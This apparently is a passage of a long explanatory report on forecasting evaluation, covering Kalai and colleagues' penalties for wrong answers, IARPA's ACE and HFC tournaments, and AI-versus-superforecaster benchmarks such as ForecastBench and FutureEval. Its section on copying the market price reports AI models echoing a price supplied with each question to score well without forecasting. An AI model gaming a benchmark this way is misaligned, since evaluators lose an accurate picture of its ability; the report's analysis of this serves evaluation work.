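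Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the question, telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% confident should answer, because answering would earn it 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% confidence, the average would be −0.2, so the model should say "I don't know."

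One experiment used SimpleQA to test the effect of penalties. In one condition, each model answered normally. In the other, it answered twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. The table gives the results when the questions did not mention any marking rule.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with check | Score with penalty of 1, normal | Score with penalty of 1, with check |
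|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that penalized wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. GPT-5's scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the check because accuracy fell by seven points.

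Explaining the penalty in the question also helped the models. It raised GPT-5's normal score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But Kalai and colleagues found that the models were still not cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

When the rule was stated, the check improved results at every penalty, including zero. At zero, a model gains nothing by declining to answer, so it used its second attempt to choose the better of its two answers. That improvement came from the extra try and has little to do with declining at the right times.

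Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could do well when the penalties are stated and still guess too readily in ordinary use, where it has to estimate how harmful a mistake would be. The method also reduces confidence to a choice between answering and declining. At a threshold of 75%, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer, whereas a Brier score would distinguish them.

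The evidence for a connection with the intelligence programs is weak. Kalai and colleagues cite school and university entrance exams as precedents for penalties and illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster. ACE's scoring rule also came from weather forecasting, so the resemblance probably reflects a common source.

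## Forecasting tournaments with a control group

A Brier score depends partly on how predictable the year's events are. In ACE, IARPA therefore had a control group forecast the same events over the same months as the five research teams. Each team had to beat the control group's simple average by a margin that IARPA had set in advance.

### Five teams and one benchmark

The teams sent in forecasts every day, and an independent evaluator scored them against what happened. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 85 questions closed in the first year, which began in September 2011, and 114 in the second. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed.

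According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the Good Judgment Project was about 70% better than the control forecast after two years, and its gain exceeded those of the other four teams combined. IARPA had asked for a gain of a little over 50% by the fourth year. If the control forecast had scored 0.30, a 70% lead would mean a score of 0.09.

Tetlock's own figures differ slightly. Kokotajlo quotes him as saying that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and its university rivals by 30% to 70%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a lead of 60% over a control group and 40% over the other teams. If the control forecast again scored 0.30, the project would have scored 0.12 and its rivals about 0.20. The rivals would then have beaten the control group by a third, just short of the 35% that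 IARPA wanted in the second year, though the closest rival may well have met the target.

Four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough forecasters, because the work took about an hour a week. Many of Good Judgment's volunteers spent dozens of hours a week for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. So the tournament partly tested recruitment, and having too few forecasters would have made a team's good formula look worse than it was.

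Tetlock and colleagues date the contest between the teams to 2011–2013, but the Good Judgment forecasts that IARPA (2017) later released cover four years. George Mason University later worked in ForeST, an IARPA program whose researchers ran a public forecasting tournament on science and technology. The losing teams also produced useful methods. One method could distinguish group members who were contributing from those who were only copying others. Another corrected for people's over- or underconfidence before averaging their forecasts.

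### Experiments inside the winning team

The contest could not show why Good Judgment won, because its volunteers, training and statistics all differed from its rivals'. The project therefore ran randomized experiments on its own forecasters. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned each of 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to a kind of training and a way of working.

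Volunteers received either no training or about 45 minutes of it, in imagining alternative futures or in probability. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers then worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and the rest joined teams of up to 25 or traded in a prediction market. The project tested every combination of training and way of working, so it could measure the effect of each with the same volunteers.

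Probability training improved accuracy more than practice in imagining possible futures did, and both were better than no training. Teams were more accurate than people who could only see others' forecasts, who were more accurate than people working in isolation. The second year repeated the most effective conditions and added a group of superforecasters. The table gives that year's average Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2, for questions open for at least a month.

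| Condition, second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone lowered the error by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. Training did not help teams in the first and last weeks, and its effect across individuals and teams combined was statistically significant only in the middle weeks. The test was slightly biased against training, because some people in the "no training" groups had practiced imagining futures the year before. Training may also explain part of the teams' advantage, since the project taught team members how to explain their forecasts and criticize one another's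 constructively.

The superforecasters' error in the middle weeks was 32% lower than that of trained teams. The project had picked the five best performers from each of the 12 first-year conditions and put these 60 people into five elite teams, so their accuracy could have come from ability, from good teammates or from the encouragement of being called superforecasters. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

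Luck explains little of their success. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a 2015 study of 743 of the volunteers, found that skill was surprisingly consistent over two years and that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted it. Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. With that correlation, we would expect a group two standard deviations better than average to be only about 1.3 better a year later. The superforecasters did not fall back toward the average at all, so their new teams or extra effort probably made them better. Tetlock and colleagues planned to separate these explanations by giving the title "superforecaster" to some ordinary forecasters and withholding it from some of the best.

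The formula for combining forecasts produced the largest gain. Tetlock and colleagues credit it with a 35% improvement over a plain average, compared with about 10% for training and 10% for working in teams or markets. The formula gave more weight to people with good records and less to old forecasts, then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing.

Extremizing makes sense because people often know different things. If ten forecasters each have a different piece of evidence that a government will fall, each may be only 70% confident. Their average is also 70%, although someone with all ten pieces would be much more confident. In the official account's example, the formula might push such an average from 70% to 90%. One way to do this is to convert the probability to odds and raise them to a power. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Raising 2.33 to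 the power 2.6 gives about 9, and odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90%.

Extremizing is risky because squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Changing 70% to 90% improves the average score only if events of that kind happen more than 80% of the time. One expert told Kokotajlo that later data suggested extremizing's success in the tournament had been a fluke. Researchers can also try many formulas on the same forecasts and keep the one that happens to work, so ACE's requirement to submit forecasts before the outcome is especially important here.

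Even good methods failed badly on some questions. One question, posed in September 2011, was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A tournament with only a few questions could easily have ranked the methods in the wrong order.

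### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

The tournament's most famous result, which did not come from its control group, appeared in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on November 1, 2013. Ignatius cited an unnamed participant in the project, who said the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepted communications and other secret data. Other newspapers repeated the figure, including The Washington Times (2014), which credited it to the top 1% of forecasters.

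The public evidence for a figure of this size involves the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network from 2010 to 2020. Analysts there traded contracts for points instead of money. For example, a contract might pay one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 0.60 then implied a 60% chance of a test. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) estimate in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on the market.

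Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and several colleagues compared this market with Good Judgment's forecasts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that in that comparison Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate on 139 questions from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so his source must have used partial results or data from an earlier year.

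The winning method pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, so the comparison did not test superforecasters alone. The following year, a market restricted to superforecasters was about as accurate as this method, so superforecasters alone would plausibly have beaten the analysts too. But that inference combines results from different years, and no published test compared the superforecasters' market with the classified one. According to a forum discussion, *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, Tetlock wrote that he would make "a big reputational bet" that superforecasters had won every possible comparison, but the main documents are classified.

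A more serious problem is that the two groups' forecasts were produced differently. The analysts traded in a market, while Good Judgment surveyed its volunteers and applied its formula to their answers. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that Good Judgment's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of its volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. So most of the 34.7% may have come from the formula. An agency could have applied a similar formula to its own analysts' forecasts, perhaps with an even better result.

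The result still matters, because IARPA had asked for methods that outperformed both conventional prediction markets and the plain average, and Good Judgment's method did. But it is evidence about ways of combining forecasts, and we can infer little from it about whether secret information is useful or whether one superforecaster is better than one analyst.

Goldstein's team also chose the best of Good Judgment's methods after seeing the scores, which normally exaggerates a lead. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of the best one. That answers the objection fairly well for the choice among those methods, but does not address the difference between surveys and markets.

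The scoring rule may have helped Good Judgment slightly, because Good Judgment rewarded its volunteers under that rule while the analysts' market used another. Each question's score was the average of its daily Brier scores, which can reward exaggeration when an event would close the question early. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day of a two-day question and no chance on the second. If it happens, the first day's error is the whole score. If it doesn't, everyone correctly forecasts 0% on the second day, and averaging the two days halves the first day's error. The first-day forecast with the lowest expected penalty is therefore 33%, not 20%.

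It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on these questions. In the discussion of the 2022 review, one commenter noted that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the ruble. Analysts could choose their questions, so some probably stayed within their fields and others treated the market as a game. A classified market can admit only people with clearances, and markets with few traders tend to have unreliable prices.

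*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the classified market with 41 of the agencies' ordinary analysis reports, which covered more than 30 regions. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so readers had to assign a probability to each forecast before anyone could score it. The market was more accurate than the reports.

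In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel (2019) argued that the comparison was unfair. The market's forecasters had volunteered, could update their forecasts and received feedback on their accuracy, whereas analysts writing a report often had only one chance to meet a policymaker's deadline. The readers who assigned probabilities to the reports may also have mixed in their own opinions. The average score of those probabilities ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, depending on the reader, and readers whose personal forecasts were more accurate also made the reports look more accurate. The study therefore partly measured differences between the readers.

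Neither the market nor ACE's methods had much effect on intelligence reports. One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market during its existence. Of the 25 people interviewed, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics and 56% blamed a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Almost half said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were.

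### The hybrid competition

ACE improved forecasts by combining those of many people. HFC, its successor, tested whether adding statistical models would improve them further. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the second of HFC's two randomized trials, which ran from April to November 2019. It included 1,085 people and 398 questions, on subjects from elections and battle deaths to oil prices and flu cases. The forecasters were workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts.

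The University of Southern California led the team that built SAGE, one of the competing systems. The team randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of its website. The government's test team ran the control group of 538 people on a separate platform, without charts or models. The table shows individual forecasters' accuracy scores, adjusted for question difficulty. Lower scores are better, and a quarter of the scores in each group were better than the figure in the last column.

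| Group | People | Help provided | Average score | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | None | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Data | 190 | Charts of past values and news | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Models | 158 | The same, plus a model's forecast | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Interactive | 199 | The same, with adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.508 |

On average, the control group did slightly better than each of the three groups that received help. Only the more skilled forecasters seem to have benefited from seeing a model's forecast. Users rarely used the adjustable controls, which the designers had added because people trust a model more when they can change it.

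SAGE did better when it combined everyone's forecasts. Its best official entry had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% lower than the best control entry's 0.3398. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports the same gain for the program.

Most of this gain came from combining people's forecasts, with little coming directly from the models. The winning entry used the control group's forecasts as well as those of SAGE's own users, so it drew on about twice as many people as the control entry. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the scores with parts of the system removed. Applying SAGE's formula to the control group's forecasts alone produced 31% of the advantage, and applying it to both groups' forecasts produced 97%. Adding the models' forecasts supplied the last 3%. The formula differed mainly in extremizing less, especially early in the season, which fits the doubts about that step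 in ACE.

The models may have improved accuracy more by informing human forecasters than by being included in the formula that combined the forecasts. On questions for which the strongest model was available, combined forecasts from people who had seen model forecasts were 6% more accurate than those from people who had not. Adding the model forecasts to the formula improved accuracy by another 2% to 3% on these questions. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself.

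About 45% of the questions were about a regularly published number, such as an interest rate, and the models did best on these. Two simple statistical models that extended past trends beat the average human forecast on these questions but were slightly behind the best combination of human forecasts. The models and the people tended to fail on different questions, which makes combining them worthwhile. SAGE's winning entry gave a model the same weight as eight average people on questions about published numbers and the same weight as four on other questions.

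Models were most useful when few people had answered. Benjamin and colleagues simulated this by removing users at random, and found that including the models prevented much of the resulting loss in the combined forecast's accuracy. An agency with thousands of questions and a limited number of forecasters might value this more than a small gain in accuracy.

Most of the models' worst forecasts came from bad data. Some organizations revised their past figures when they published new ones, and technical faults corrupted the counts of violent events. The resulting forecasts were often extreme, so they were occasionally excellent but more often terrible. More complex models, including a neural network, did worse than the simple ones. This may be due more to the competition than to the models, because the rules prohibited manual tuning and the test team sometimes announced a new data source only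 a few hours before the questions appeared. Questions without an obvious data series were even harder, and the models built for them either covered very few questions or were inaccurate.

### What the designs made it possible to know

HFC recruited 538 people as a live control group and had them forecast for eight months without help. A stored baseline would have been cheaper but misleading, because scores on different questions aren't comparable. For example, SAGE's winning score of 0.3065 is worse than the 0.28 that Good Judgment's trained teams achieved in the middle weeks of ACE's second year, but this doesn't show that forecasting got worse between 2013 and 2019. Compared with the control group's results, 0.3065 was a good score for the 2019 questions.

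The size of the gain also depends on how the control group's forecasts are combined. ACE used a plain average, which is fairly easy to beat, while HFC compared SAGE with the best of several methods of combining the control group's forecasts. In a separate analysis by Benjamin and colleagues, a plain average of human forecasts scored 0.397. Against that baseline, SAGE's gain would have been about 23%, assuming the two analyses covered the same questions. ACE's 70% and HFC's 10% are therefore not comparable measures of progress.

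Giving everyone the same questions removes another source of doubt, as long as outsiders can check the list. In ACE's third year, 139 of Good Judgment's 161 questions also appeared on the classified market, but Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know which ones. Even with a shared list, forecasters who choose what to answer may choose easy questions, so Mellers et al. and Benjamin et al. adjusted individual scores for question difficulty.

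IARPA fixed ACE's targets in the call for proposals, which limited how much the organizers could reinterpret a result afterwards. But a fixed target does not prevent a team from submitting many entries and reporting the best. In HFC, each team had 40 official entries and up to 60 experimental ones, and the published 10% figure compares the best official entry on each side.

Random assignment was the only part of these designs that could show what caused an improvement, and it was relatively inexpensive once the forecasters were in place. In HFC, the SAGE team gave some users a 30-minute course on probability and models, and had others read popular articles about forecasting that gave no practical advice. The two groups had been about equally accurate beforehand, but afterwards the trained group was ahead by 0.56 standard deviations, a much clearer effect than any the trial found for the models.

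## Comparing AI forecasters with people

Philip Tetlock, who co-led ACE's winning team, later helped design a widely used test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where he works. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, describes the test. The test is linked to ACE through Tetlock himself and through the paper, which cites his book on superforecasting and uses superforecasters as its human standard. The funding came from a grant by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, rather than from the intelligence community.

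Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs another comparison called FutureEval. Its design is closer to ACE's because people and AI systems answer the same new questions in the same season, but this similarity alone doesn't show that ACE influenced it. In 2026, neither comparison found a significant difference between the best AI systems and top human forecasters. How much that result means depends on which people took part, what they were asked and how precise the measurements were.

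### How ForecastBench works

Earlier researchers had mostly tested language models on questions with known outcomes, such as whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. That question is a fair test for a model whose training data end in 2022, but useless for newer models whose training data cover 2023. Developers can also misjudge when a model's training data end. Karger and colleagues therefore used only questions about the future, as ACE had.

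The benchmark works as follows:

1. Every night, software collects questions from nine sources. *Market questions* come from four forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. *Dataset questions* come from templates that the software fills in with published statistics.
2. Every two weeks, FRI releases a set of questions, currently 250 of each kind. Developers get 24 hours to submit a probability for each, which is too short for people to do the work by hand.
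3. Software scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known. A dataset question can ask about as many as eight dates, from a week to ten years away.
4. FRI averages each system's scores on the two kinds of question, giving them equal weight.

One market question from September 2025 was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of that month. A dataset question from the same round was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than in an average 30 days of the preceding year.

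The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on a sample of 200 questions. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096 on the scale from 0 to 1. The median of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

These scores were directly comparable because everyone had answered the same questions. Later models answered different ones, so FRI now adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

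adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market gave an event a 90% chance and it happened, the difficulty is 0.01. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04, 0.03 worse than the market. If the market gave another event only a 30% chance and it happened, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has a Brier score of 0.36, 0.13 better than the market. Adjusting for difficulty therefore favors the second forecaster, despite the much worse Brier score.

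For dataset questions, which have no market price, FRI uses a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge that the comparison between superforecasters and newer AI models depends entirely on other AI models that answered some of the same questions as each group.

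In 2026, FRI began converting the results to a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √score). Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100.

A new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because FRI found that reliable accuracy estimates take about that long. A preliminary leaderboard ranks systems after about ten days, but only on dataset questions. The longer wait seems justified. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still was by mid-April. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of ACE's winning team, sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

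### How FutureEval works

In FutureEval, developers enter AI forecasting programs (bots), and ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus answer some of the same questions. The spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

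Metaculus then combines the ten best bots into a team and compares it with the team of professionals. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison. This is stricter than HFC's practice of comparing the best official entry on each side.

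The score uses logarithms instead of squared errors. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bot team gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. If an event happens after the bots said 60% and the professionals said 66%, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or about −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

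The table combines the results for 2024 and 2025 in Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) with those of the two later rounds.

| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
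| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points was far from significant (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, a gap that size is like the bots forecasting 50% and the professionals 50.1% when the event happens. The gap of 20.03 points a year earlier is like 50% against 61%. The intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 don't come close to overlapping, so the bots clearly gained on the professionals.

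Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, to −12.08 with all 274 of the summer's bots. ACE's winning formula avoided this problem by giving more weight to forecasters with good records.

### Parity and its margin of error

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reported that by July 2026 several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark. The leading system came from the forecasting company Cassi AI, and the others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In October 2025, FRI had projected parity for November 2026, about four months after this result.

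For each system, FRI tested the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A high p-value means that the results would not be surprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It does not show that they are equal, because a small or noisy test can easily produce a high p-value when there is a real difference.

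Earlier FutureEval results show why a lead that is not statistically significant should not be taken as parity. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the professionals led by 8.9 points, but the interval just included zero, so the lead was not significant. They won the next two rounds by 17.7 and 20.03 points.

The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. In spring 2026, it ranged from a lead of almost five points for the professionals to a lead of more than two for the bots. The summer score was closer to zero, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its interval is wider. A p-value of 0.935 for such a small gap implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the interval extends about six points in each direction.

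To show that two groups are about equally accurate, a tester has to decide how large a difference would matter and check that the whole interval falls within that margin. With a margin of five points, the spring result barely passes and the summer result fails. With three points, both fail. The tester should fix the margin in advance, as IARPA did with ACE's targets, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the desired answer.

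ForecastBench's intervals are also wide. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recalculated the market scores from public data. The superforecasters' average error was 0.0173 lower than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's was 0.0220 lower, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Given these intervals, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.02 in the superforecasters' favor to about 0.03 in Cassi's. FRI estimated in 2025 that the best models were improving by 0.015 a year on market questions. At that rate, Cassi's system could be more than a year behind the superforecasters or nearly two years ahead of them.

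FRI acknowledged that the intervals overlapped substantially and said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It used the word "likely" in its headline, which seems fair if parity means a gap too small for the benchmark to detect.

### Human forecasts from 2024

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds note in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the newest systems and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. FRI uses the difficulty adjustment to address this, though it agrees that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

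On market questions, the adjustment compares each side with the market prices of its own period. If the markets became more accurate after 2024, their prices were harder for Cassi to beat and the comparison understates its ability, while a fall in accuracy would make the comparison overstate it. The adjustment could also mislead if beating the market is easier on some questions than on others. Dominus found that forecasters outperform the market most when it is least certain, but that allowing for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their expected score by only 0.0006.

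The human sample is small as well. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had closed by August 2026, and these counted for half their overall score. Developers have also had two years to study the sources and templates of the dataset questions, which the superforecasters were seeing for the first time.

Comparing Brier Index scores from different months can be misleading because the index includes the average difficulty of the whole pool of questions. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because that average had risen, although none of their forecasts had changed. Cassi's 76.6 in August was therefore a slight lead over the superforecasters, even though it was lower than their April figure.

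ACE would not have needed the adjustment, because its control group answered the same questions as the research teams over the same months. FutureEval also avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of how current systems compare with current people. FRI promised a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

### Little teamwork and no updating

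Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its April article goes further, saying they did not work in teams. But Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine days, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. They could also answer questions beyond the 20 each had started with.

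This was still a much weaker setup than ACE's, where elite teams kept revising their forecasts for months. An average of eight superforecasters answered each ForecastBench question, while Good Judgment says even its most basic contracts typically use at least 16.

FRI also combined the human forecasts by taking the median, although a better formula for combining forecasts had produced the largest gain in ACE. AI developers can combine forecasts however they like. For their entries in late 2025, xAI averaged eight forecasts from its Grok model, and Cassi used several models plus another to review their reasoning. ForecastBench therefore compares heavily engineered AI systems with a fairly simple version of the human method.

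The lack of updating affects people and AI systems more equally, because the AI systems also submit one forecast per question in each round. It mainly limits which skills the result covers. ForecastBench tests how well a system judges the evidence on one day, while ACE also rewarded forecasters for noticing when events had changed the odds.

Some evidence about longer contests comes from the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete on the same leaderboard. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models could not match the best human forecasters, but he reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he changed his mind. On August 20, 2026, a bot led the summer cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Rankings partway through a contest depend heavily on luck, and the best human forecasters may not all have entered.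 Still, these rankings are hard to reconcile with the large human lead of 2025.

ACE would have tested this objection with an experiment, as the Good Judgment Project did with teamwork. A new round of ForecastBench could randomly assign superforecasters to work alone or in teams, then combine their forecasts using ACE's best formula. The results would show how much the simple 2024 arrangement had reduced their accuracy.

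### Questions nobody needed answered

Good Judgment gets its question topics from people with decisions to make, and argues that forecasts without such a purpose risk becoming a parlor game. It cites examples from FRI's market questions, including whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The dataset questions, which include whether a chess player's rating will rise, are even further from what decision-makers need.

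FRI uses such questions for practical reasons: software can produce hundreds of them every two weeks and usually look up the answers, whereas ACE had about 100 questions a year. Having more questions makes it easier to tell good systems apart. FRI considers the market questions the better test of human-like judgment, since many of them concern unusual events with no data series to consult.

ForecastBench's dataset questions probably favor AI. HFC had found that simple statistical models beat the average human forecast on questions about regularly published numbers. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions, and by July, 17 entries were ahead on the preliminary leaderboard. These results are consistent with HFC's, but they are weaker evidence of how well AI can forecast events such as a coup or a ceasefire.

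Many of the market questions are also so easy that they don't separate forecasters well. Dominus found that half of them had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. ACE's rule of thumb, that a reasonable forecast should lie between 10% and 90%, would have excluded these.

Even ACE's questions were often precise substitutes for the broader ones officials cared about. But IARPA's program manager chose which questions to assign, so someone in the intelligence community decided whether each was worth asking. FutureEval has no equivalent customer, although Metaculus's staff write its questions by hand. Its questions can be multiple-choice or numerical as well as yes-or-no.

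Scott Alexander, a writer who follows AI forecasting closely, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he asks how well this carries over to other kinds, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chances of a stock market crash. ForecastBench's first round included a related task. Half of its 1,000 questions asked for the probabilities of two events happening together or separately, such as a recession and a record high in the stock market. With these questions included, the best model scored 0.130 on the test, where lower is better. The superforecasters did not answer them, but Karger and colleagues estimated their score at 0.076 by multiplying their forecasts for the separate events. The models were from 2024, so the gap may have closed since.

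### Copying the market price

For each market question, entrants on ForecastBench's main leaderboard receive the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that several models repeated this price. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Because market prices are usually accurate, this earned a good score without much forecasting.

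Models forecast much better on market questions when they are given the market price. FRI runs its own test models on the same questions with and without it. According to Dominus, their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so on average these models made the market's forecast worse.

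About 75% of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the market price they were given. In a stricter test, Dominus compared 527 entries with a more recent market price, from the day the forecasts were due, and found that 442 were significantly less accurate.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored about five points higher than the copier, so copying alone can't account for their scores. But Cassi's system may have beaten the market by luck, as a few of 527 equally good entries would. No entry's lead over the market remained significant after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in an FRI survey who made the same point about luck in comparisons with the superforecasters.

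Dominus argues that this correction is unnecessary for Cassi, because FRI had already singled out its system in July. That argument is weak, because FRI singled out the system for leading the leaderboard, and that ranking was based on many of the same results. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, because FRI had chosen them as its human standard before anyone had a score.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". The comparison was therefore fair in this respect, but neither side's score measures judgment independent of the market. Cassi's earlier entry compared its own forecast with the market price and asked a model to reconsider if the two differed significantly. This step improved the entry's Brier score by almost 0.01.

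An AI system with a search tool can find market prices even when the tester withholds them. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions as well as the market did. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, though this is the company's account of its own product.

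In ACE, IARPA scored each team by its improvement over the control group's average forecast, so a team that copied that average would have shown no gain. Dominus proposes a similar baseline for ForecastBench, a line on the leaderboard marking the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. FutureEval hides the professionals' forecasts, which stops bots from copying them, but bots can still consult other markets.

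### Information leaking into tests on past events

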